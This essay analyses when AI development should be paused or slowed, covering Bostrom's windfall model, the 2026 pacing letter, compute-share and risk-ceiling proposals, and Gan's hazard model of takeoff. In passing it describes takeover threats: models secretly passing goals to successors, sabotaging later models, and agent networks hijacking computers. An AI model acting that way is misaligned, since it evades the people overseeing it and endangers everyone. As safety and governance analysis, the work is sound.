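The models so far assume that safety research cuts the risk by the same fraction each year. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not precisely distinguish from superintelligence. Researchers could then study the real system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He calls this burst a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

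In this version, the launch date is the time until AGI exists plus any deliberate pause after that. The risk at launch is

p₀ × e^(−R)

where R adds up, over all the stages, the rate of progress r in each stage times the years spent in it.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the yearly reduction rises to 70% for 3.6 months, then drops to 25% for a year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. A starting risk of 50% falls to about 30% by the time AGI arrives, to 21% over the next 3.6 months and to 15% over the following year. The best plan is to launch then, after a pause of 1.3 years. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is only 3.6 months, and with 80% it is three years.

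At a starting risk of 50%, each month of the windfall lowers the risk by about 2.5 points. That is about seven times as much as an average month before AGI, which lowers it by about a third of a point. This is the clearest numerical version of the case for waiting, but it depends on a 70% rate that Bostrom chose to illustrate what he expects. The calculation is not evidence that the windfall will happen.

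The advice to be "swift to harbor" comes from also letting people speed up the arrival of AGI. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan in this scenario is to skip the five years, build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch comes four years sooner, but the risk is about 10.5% instead of 8.2%. Among 8 billion people, the extra risk means about 180 million expected deaths, while four years of ordinary deaths, at 62 million a year, come to about 250 million. Someone who counts only people now alive therefore has a reason to hurry, though not an overwhelming one. Bostrom also doubts that anyone can much change when AGI arrives, since that depends on technical difficulty and competition.

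Testing is another reason to save some delay for the end. In a further version, nobody knows how risky the finished system is, but developers can test it repeatedly. A dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes, so developers launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

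Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading company uses up its own lead, since this needs no new regulator. But he puts any current lead at a few months, much less than 1.3 years. Even the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year for the United States alone would fall short. Anyone who accepts the windfall and a starting risk of 50% therefore needs an agreement between countries for a pause that long. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

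### If future generations count

Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all later generations from existing. If those generations count, the argument for hurrying looks much weaker. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its basic model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. Few people who care at all about their descendants would think this a bad trade.

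If future people count as much as present ones, ordinary deaths hardly affect the result. The main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first, and Carlsmith assumes the chance of this is 0.1% a year. With that figure and the same progress in safety, the launch should wait until the risk is below about 1%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. Binder compared the same two dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

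Counting future generations removes most of the reason to hurry before transformative AI is close, but there is still a reason to slow down once it is. If the windfall is real, a month of delay at that point still lowers the risk more than an earlier month would. People who care about future generations would want both an early slowdown and a late one, so they should wait only if slowing down now would reduce how much they can slow down later.

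Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy defense, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom also thinks Bostrom misjudges what living people want. He suspects that most would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and that many care what happens after they die. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence, whereas Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

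Bostrom replied to similar criticism on the forum LessWrong that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other views, and that studying one part of a complicated moral question at a time is useful. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present people than on future ones. That is true, but a government can favour its present citizens and still think it terrible if nobody came after them. His calculations, however, count only the harm extinction does to the people it kills.

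### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and lists fourteen ways in which pausing, or campaigning for a pause, could backfire. The rules might add paperwork without improving safety, drive research abroad or underground, or exempt the military and so push AI towards weapons. Countries might cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating, and enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of state control. A pause could also cause a recession, leave the world exposed to dangers that better AI would have reduced, or become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI progress could be explosive once it ended.

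Other items on the list could happen without a pause. Campaigning for one might draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify the race between countries. It might radicalise some supporters, or provoke companies into playing down the risk and sidelining safety researchers. If nobody listened and no catastrophe followed, people might stop believing the warnings. If a pause did happen but came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it.

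A critic on LessWrong replied that most of these describe failed pauses, because AI has not really paused if research moves abroad, countries cheat or algorithms keep improving. The critic added that the world controls nuclear material without having become totalitarian, that companies already play down the risk, and that a pause in 2026 would not be too early even if one in 2023 might have been.

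This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a successful pause would be harmful, but it helps less with deciding whether to try for one. Campaigners who ask for a strict worldwide pause may get a weak national one, so they have to consider how likely that is and how much harm it would do. Bostrom's list gives no probabilities, so it cannot settle whether to try either.

Most of the dangers on the list also apply to a late pause. Countries would have at least as much reason to cheat when transformative AI was close, and armed forces would press harder for an exemption. Only two count mainly against acting early: people will regret a pause that came too soon, and they will stop listening to warnings that seem to have been wrong. But warnings that are ignored do not always lose their influence. Companies ignored the 2023 letter, yet by 2026 several of their leaders were calling for slower progress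 themselves.

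## The case for preparing now and slowing at a set threshold

Stopping AI may take years to arrange, and a month of delay may be worth most shortly before transformative AI arrives. Anyone who believes both has a reason to start the slow work now, such as training inspectors and negotiating with China, and to keep the restrictions for later. People who take this middle position usually want to decide in advance what will trigger the slowdown.

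Carlsmith's call to "build the brakes" is the general argument for preparing, and it resembles the argument for insurance. Society may spend money on inspectors and equipment it doesn't need if the danger turns out to be small, but the loss is far greater if the danger is large and nobody has the means to stop. Preparation therefore appeals even to people who doubt a slowdown will ever be necessary, which makes it easier to agree on than a slowdown.

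### From conditional pauses to the July letter

The conditional plans of 2023 covered many kinds of dangerous abilities. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that a company pause when one of its models failed a safety test. Anthropic's policy, published that September, was to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. By 2026 attention had moved to one ability, doing AI research, because a company whose models design better models might advance faster than anyone could check the results.

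The employees' July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was about this ability. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. On the first day 1,134 people signed, including Amodei and two of his co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later passed 1,300.

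OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Both companies have also said in 2026 that they might slow down if others verifiably did the same.

The word "verifiably" is important in that offer because a company that cannot see inside its rivals' data centres cannot tell whether they have slowed down. For now, every company can therefore make the offer without having to act on it. Tools for checking would let a rival or a government take up the offer, and would also show whether the companies meant it.

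### Four ways to slow AI

About a week after the letter appeared, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out what the US government could require. It proposes four instruments, roughly in order of difficulty, with the second and third as alternatives.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which the government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running finished models for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money but could not train anything new. A company could still evade the spirit of the rule by generating training data before the pause to use afterwards, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The group sees this pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

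A longer-lasting rule would make companies devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, such as 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Regulators cannot easily tell safety research from capabilities research, since many projects contain some of both. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use.

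Publication would not remove the problem entirely. The group assumes in its calculations that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the amount that effectively goes to making models stronger. Requiring companies to publish every experiment could also make the safety research worse, because they may keep their best methods out of the experiments and researchers would end up studying systems unlike the ones that matter. The group would therefore begin with a share of about 5%, let companies withhold code that reveals how a model is built, and raise the share once the rules seem to work.

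The customer share also has a loophole. A company could have an outside firm use its model to produce training data and then buy that data. The proposal would ban such purchases and training on customers' data. It would also put auditors inside the companies with much the same access as employees.

Another option is to limit which models may help with AI research. The group suggests allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A model that secretly aimed to pass its goals on to its successor would then have to wait nine months for the chance. The public would probably also use new models before the companies used them for research, which would give outsiders time to notice problems. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, because if they are right, a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one and the rule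 would barely slow research.

### A ceiling on risk

The group's preferred instrument is also the hardest to run. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to a catastrophe, and the government would forbid the company to exceed a set level of risk. A company with good evidence of safety could then advance quickly. If it caught a model trying to sabotage the next one, it would have a strong reason to withdraw that model instead of just training its successor more slowly. Fixed compute shares lack this advantage, and most of the extra time they provide comes while AI is still fairly weak.

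To show what the ceiling might be, the group supposes that AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to get from the Automated Coder to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% on that path, and at around 40% if the United States uses a ceiling while staying ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this works out at roughly 1% per company per month. If the risks are independent, the total over 18 months is

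1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

The group admits this is enormous. American aviation rules cap the chance of catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight hour.

The monthly risk ceiling would also have to fall if the slowdown worked. Suppose pacing stretches the 18 months to 30. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month would then create a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57% per company per month. A monthly limit alone doesn't reward companies for finishing sooner or penalize them for taking longer, so it makes sense only if somebody also tracks the total risk.

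Nobody can yet measure such risks to within half a percentage point. The evaluation group METR has assessed frontier companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that METR's risk report gives no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a government could press them for high ones against a company it disliked. Washington's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 makes government pressure a serious worry. Compute shares are cruder, but they apply to every company equally and are easier to check.

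### When to start, and Plan A

The AI Futures Project's team agrees on aggressive pacing only from the Automated Coder milestone onwards, but its proposal explains why a plan to wait until then could fail. The government might change its mind before then. People might also still be arguing about whether AI had reached the milestone when it reached more dangerous ones.

This is why the whole team wants pilots now. Its top recommendation is a pilot in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their compute to published safety research. Even if transformative AI is further away than the team expects, the research would have some value, and officials would learn which parts of the publication rule do not work. The team would also choose the auditors in advance and decide what they may see, so that nobody has to negotiate this in an emergency.

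Preparation could also make an international stop much less disruptive. Without it, the group thinks each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips, because other countries could not reliably tell what the chips were doing. If engineers had already modified data centres so that they could run models but not train them, hospitals and businesses could keep the AI they depend on. A government that expects less disruption is also more likely to keep its promise to stop.

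Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, instead puts an international deal before any serious regulation at home. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is at the level of top experts, and start again in 2040. In August 2026 the group wrote that it may be better to begin with American rules and then try to extend them.

Much of the difference between the two plans comes from how much time each has. The United States acting alone has only about a year, so it has good reason to keep most of that year for the period after the Automated Coder. Plan A has ten years, so the two countries can slow AI well before it matches top experts and still pause for five years once it does. Some readers wanted more time and favoured a version called Plan S, which aims for over 25 years. The group replied that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

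The trigger that suits a single country may come much too late for an agreement that has decades to use. Someone could therefore reject an early slowdown by one country because it would waste a scarce year, but still support an early treaty.

### Preparing without promising to slow

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends preparation but is much less sure about pacing. It found that the July letter gave no specific justification for its claims, and looked for evidence itself.

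The paper found the most support for the claim that AI is close to automating AI research. The length of software tasks models can complete was doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. A simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

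IFP thought there was weaker evidence that all this was speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested a speedup, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had not found one by August 2026. The evidence has since become stronger. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

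IFP calls "pacing" a vague term and proposes an "if-then" definition. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to move people and compute into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP says AI might still improve much faster then than it does today. The AI Futures Project uses the same word for rules that could leave a company 5% of its compute for making models more capable, so two people who both support "pacing" may want very different policies.

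In the meantime, IFP recommends 23 measures. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Others would fund ways to check what AI chips are doing, including a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. IFP also wants American and Chinese officials to work on common guidelines. It fears that without such preparation, a frightened public might demand crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres.

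Several of the 23 would help the American industry to grow. IFP wants enough electricity and data centres to keep the United States ahead, and stricter controls on chip exports, to give the country more time to deal with the risks. A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown. But the companies would probably use the new data centres to train stronger models unless something stopped them, and IFP does not recommend stopping them yet. It wants near-term measures to cost little, or to bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves small. Most slowdowns would not meet that standard, because they are expensive if they prove unnecessary.

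### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei gave two reasons in September 2026 for wanting to slow down. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, he was alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in and feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

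His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with rivals such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Some coordination among companies would need government help because of legal obstacles, and the third step depends on other governments.

In November he added an outline for a law, which Parekh (2026) describes in the newsletter post *AI* as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Capability thresholds would also stop a company from training or deploying a model unless its safety and security had improved to match. This is a conditional slowdown in which the company has to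 show that it may continue.

The newest part of this approach is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help improve the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which the new model may still help with safety and security. The Straits Times took the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the 14-day wait might get longer.

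The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule works the same way, so the three can be compared directly. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every three months, and six more generations remain before AI becomes extremely dangerous.

| Waiting period | Time spent using an older model for research | Longest possible delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic now) | 15% | 12 weeks |
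| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | 66% to 99% | 12 to 18 months |
| Nine months (AI Futures Project) | 100%, always three generations behind | 4.5 years |

The last column assumes that research stops completely during each wait, but the company would continue it with its older models, so the real delays would be shorter, perhaps much shorter. The proposed law could still make a noticeable difference, while Anthropic's present rule can make hardly any.

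*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is the source of the six generations. Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h and offering to slow to 50. He now thought 85 would have been more accurate, and that the driver should stop. The comparison is fair to Anthropic's waiting period, but less fair to a law that would also let the government block training.

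Besides waiting 14 days, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways to detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. It is half of a three-month lead, though almost nothing to someone who thinks safety research needs another ten years.

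On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The proposal resembles a series of triggers, with a possible stop at each one.

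### Sacks and Karpf object

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has attacked these proposals. In September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). A company doesn't need permission to slow down on its own, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. But it falls behind its competitors if it does, and agreeing with them to slow down together may break competition law.

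In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies were asking for rules that would protect them from smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A law that covers only companies near the frontier would not apply to most of those businesses. It would still burden a start-up trying to reach the frontier, and audits would cost it a larger share of its income than they would cost a big lab.

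The waiting period itself might do the opposite of what Sacks fears. It would apply when a company trained a much stronger frontier model, so it would mostly slow the leading company. A company six months behind could use its newest model straight away and catch up.

Karpf criticizes the plan from the opposite side. He agrees that an unregulated race is likely to end badly, but he does not want Amodei to decide how fast it should go. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. A company in that position would benefit from many kinds of slowdown, particularly one that froze every company at its current level. This is a good reason for someone else to set the thresholds and check compliance, whatever Amodei's motives are.

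### Will anyone keep the promise?

It is easier for a company to promise to slow down later than to keep that promise when the time comes. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It could reasonably argue that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, but that was equally true when it made the commitments in 2023. The difference by 2026 was that AI was more capable and Anthropic's business was worth much more, as supporters of an early pause would have predicted.

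Nine months later, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin reported. The 14-day wait followed within weeks. Amodei said no incident caused the training delay. He described the company's voluntary steps as experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to end them. Outsiders can no longer hold it to its 2023 promise to stop training, even if they think its safety measures are inadequate.

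Anthropic kept its September promise to let in outside evaluators. METR's November finding about the speed of Anthropic's research suggests that such access can reveal things a company might prefer to keep quiet. But a company gives up far less by letting evaluators in than by stopping, so keeping this promise is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would pause for a year.

Putting the trigger into law would help, because a company cannot repeal a law when it becomes inconvenient. A later government still can, and President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, which included a compute threshold. A rule would probably last longer if stopping were the default and a company had to earn permission to continue. Officials would then have to approve a dangerous project before it could proceed, whereas under most present rules it can proceed if they do nothing.

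How reliable the trigger has to be depends on the alternative. Let p, L and E again stand for the chance that the danger comes first, the cost of acting too late and the cost of acting too early. Let s be the chance that a prepared trigger works, meaning that people notice the threshold in time, keep their promise and slow AI enough. Leaving out the cost of preparing, the expected losses are

Slow now: (1 − p) × E

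Prepare and wait for the trigger: p × L × (1 − s)

As before, p is 20%, L is 20 points of risk and E is 1 point. The expected loss is 0.8 points from slowing now and 4 × (1 − s) points from waiting for the trigger, where s is the chance that the trigger works. Waiting is therefore better only if s is above 80%. If noticing that the threshold has been crossed, keeping the promise and slowing AI enough are independent, each needs about a 93% chance of success. If each has a 70% chance, the expected loss from waiting is 2.6 points, more than three times the loss from slowing now.

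Waiting becomes the better choice if an early slowdown would often prevent a later one. With a 50% chance of that, E rises to 11 and slowing now has an expected loss of 8.8 points. On these figures, waiting would be better even if the trigger never worked. Anyone who prefers a trigger because an early slowdown would waste the lead or the public's patience therefore needs to be right about that waste, but can be fairly pessimistic about whether the trigger would work.

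### Preparation instead of action

Preparing can also become a comfortable way to avoid slowing down. Politicians can announce a research programme without upsetting investors, and a company can ask for international tools while it trains its next model. The July letter made this easy because it asked for help with the tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan put it, without requiring signatories to say what would make it necessary.

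Events in the months after the letter partly support this worry. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, while the models kept improving. That is a short time for Congress, but AI could advance a lot in eleven weeks if research is going nearly twice as fast as it used to.

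Some preparations give a government something it could use in a crisis. Evaluators who already work inside a company know where to look, and a pilot of the compute shares would show whether auditors can measure them. Amodei also credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents, which could be useful even if the two countries never agree on a slowdown. A statement of principles is worth much less, because it leaves the hard negotiations until the danger comes.

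Setting a deadline for each pilot would make it harder for preparation to go on indefinitely. If the government required companies to put 5% of their compute into published safety research by next June, everyone could see in July whether they had done it. Companies that refused such a small restriction would be unlikely to accept a year's pause after the Automated Coder. Some employees have already lost patience with preparing. VandeHei and Allen report that in late November many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

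## Whether a month of delay reduces more risk early or late

People who want to save a slowdown for later mostly assume that a month of delay reduces more risk when transformative AI is near. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that can test this assumption. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan finds that a long pause usually does the most good at the start, and that waiting is better only under particular assumptions about safety research.

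The "start" here is the Automated Coder milestone, so an early pause in this model begins right after it. The model covers one company through the takeoff period, which ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It does not directly address a pause in December 2026, although its formula gives some idea of what one would be worth.

Gan takes the main inputs, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk of an AI takeover at full speed, from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Both are judgments, so the results show what follows from these inputs and are not a forecast.

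### Danger from having a model and from building the next one

Gan measures danger as a hazard, meaning the chance per month of the catastrophe, if it has not happened yet. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability. Each month the model is in use gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability rises, not on how long the rise takes.

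Suppose the current model carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month and the step to the next model adds 0.05. If a company takes six months over the step, the total is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. If it takes a year, the total is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. Going slower increases the total because the company spends longer with a risky model and still takes the same step. A slowdown helps only if people use the time to make the models safer.

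Hazards add up over time, but a total of 1.5 cannot mean a 150% chance of catastrophe. The danger in the second month matters only if the world got through the first. If H is the total, or cumulative, hazard, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

The totals of 0.11 and 0.17 correspond to probabilities of about 10% and 16%. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

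Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard. In Gan's main scenario, the company normally spends 5% of its compute on safety. A month of research at that rate removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and eight months would halve it. Because the knowledge makes every later model safer, research done at the start reduces hazard throughout the takeoff period.

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so Gan inferred the 8.3%. The AI Futures Project guessed that a ceiling on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the very start and works out how productive research would have to be to achieve it. Because the model assumes that an early pause works, its results are not evidence that one would, but they can show how the benefit changes when the pause starts later.

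### The value of a month

For a short pause, the hazard saved per month is

v = mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. At the start of takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is about 0.002:

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

A one-month pause at that point would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Each further month helps a little less because less hazard remains, and a full year brings the chance down to 40%.

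The table applies Gan's formulas to later dates. Safety research stays at 5% of compute during the pause, and the company then resumes its original path.

| Month of takeoff | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month (v) | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
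| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

The value of delay turns negative at month 15.9. By then the company has a dangerous model, and little of the takeoff remains in which new knowledge could reduce risk. A year-long pause starting in month 17 would be worse than no pause, because the world would spend that year with a model whose hazard is 0.18 a month.

It matters little whether the pause begins at once or six months into takeoff, but leaving it until the last few months would be a serious mistake. In this scenario, AI improves slowly at first and then very fast, so three quarters of the total hazard falls in roughly the last three months. Governments that wait for alarming models before they pause could easily act too late.

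If the company moves its capability research compute into safety during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast. A one-month pause at the start is then worth 0.255, pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7, and a one-year pause at the start leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the company instead gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

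People who think 75% is far too high can still use the timing result. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. A lower total risk shrinks A and w in the same proportion, so the best date stays the same, but a pause at any date becomes less valuable.

The late pauses look this bad partly because the company keeps using its newest model throughout. It could switch that model off and go back to an older one. If this entirely removed the hazard of standing still, a 12-month pause in month 17 would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 62%. That is much better than 90%, but still well short of what an early pause achieves. Switching off the newest model would also deprive the company of its best AI researcher, and would do nothing about stolen copies.

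### When it pays to wait

The table assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that nothing learned early goes out of date. Supporters of waiting doubt both.

Gan tests these two doubts separately and together. In each case the company pauses for 12 months and moves its capability compute into safety research.

| How productive safety research is by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
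|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A threefold rise in the productivity of safety research doesn't by itself change the best date for a delay, because productivity rises with capability and most of the capability gain comes at the end. By month 9.2, safety research is only about 1.2 times as productive as at the start. When it reaches three times, there is almost no risk left that a delay could reduce.

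If half of the early knowledge also fades, the best time to pause is month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the company's risk by only about three points compared with pausing at once. Losing half of the early knowledge raises the risk by far more, 15 points if the company pauses at once and about 12 if it pauses at the best time. Finding safety methods that last would therefore be more useful than finding the best time to pause.

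A longer takeoff makes waiting somewhat more attractive. Gan repeated the calculation with a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18. With both changes, the best time to start a pause moves to month 26, and waiting until then cuts the risk by 50 points instead of 43.8. With fading knowledge alone, the best time is month 21. If all knowledge lasts, the best time to pause is still the start.

The disagreement with Bostrom's case for a late pause is smaller than it looks. A reduction of 8.3% a month is about 64% a year, close to the 70% a year that Bostrom assumed for the burst after AGI, so that burst has in effect already begun when Gan's takeoff starts. Someone could agree with both Bostrom and Gan, and hold that a pause before the Automated Coder would be wasteful and a pause in the last weeks of takeoff would be too late.

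### What a month would be worth today

One can apply the same formula, with some caution, to a pause before takeoff. Almost all the hazard would still be ahead, so A would be about 1.386, and today's models would add little hazard during the pause. The value of a month's delay would then depend almost entirely on m, the lasting protection from a month of present-day safety research.

If research today were as productive as Gan assumes it will be at the start of takeoff, and all of it stayed useful, a month of delay now would be worth about as much as a month then. Bostrom assumes that research before AGI cuts the risk by 10% a year. At that rate, m is about 0.009 and a month of delay now is worth 0.012, a tenth of its value at the start of takeoff. If half the knowledge is no longer useful by takeoff, a month now is worth a twentieth of that value.

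An early pause could still be useful under these figures, since a treaty that delays AI by ten years before takeoff could do as much good as a one-year delay when takeoff begins. But a country that can delay AI for only one year should save that delay for the start of takeoff, unless it thinks safety research is already several times more productive than Bostrom supposed. Amodei argues that current models have made this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but says it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

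### The case for late time within takeoff

The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, takes the opposite view of the takeoff period. It says that time late in takeoff is worth the most, because going too fast is more dangerous then and because smarter AIs can do more useful work on alignment and governance. This is one reason it prefers a ceiling on monthly risk to fixed compute shares.

Gan compared this ceiling with rules that take effect earlier. Each rule delays development by a year at most. The compute floors reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research from the start, and the pause comes whenever it does the most good. The last column shows the rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, which slows them mostly near the end. The figures show how many percentage points each rule takes off the chance of catastrophe, so a minus sign means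 the rule raises it.

| Assumption about safety research or danger | Compute floors | Pause with more safety research | Risk ceiling | Older models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Research a quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 | −12.1 |
| Half of early knowledge fades | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Productivity triples as models improve | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
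| Productivity grows with compute | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 36.0 |
| Danger continues after takeoff | 64.3 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

In the main scenario, the ceiling does far worse than the cruder floors. Moving at full speed, the company doesn't reach the ceiling until month 13. Until then it spends only 5% of its compute on safety, and afterwards it has to advance slowly with a model that is already dangerous. When research is unproductive, this slow period lasts so long that the total danger is greater than if the company had stayed at full speed.

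But the ceiling reduces risk slightly more than the floors when stronger models or more compute make safety research more productive. The AI Futures Project expects them to, so its preference for the ceiling is consistent with that view. The early rules are the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which row is right, because they lower the risk in every row.

The ceiling also works much better if the company prepares for it. Gan's scenario sets the ceiling at about 1.6% per company per month, and without any safety knowledge the final model's hazard would be 57 times that. Even if the company used all its compute for safety research, it would need 17.2 months to learn enough to meet the ceiling. A year's delay gives it 30 months in total, but it also has to develop the models in that time.

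The company can manage this by doing only safety research for the first 7.5 months and then spending about 40% of its compute on safety for the rest of takeoff. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose about half the value of the company's services over the first two years but only 4.1% over five, because the company returns to normal once takeoff is over. This plan still meets the ceiling but puts the delay at the beginning. An assessor who enforced a ceiling could ask for such a plan in advance, instead of waiting until the company was about to exceed it.

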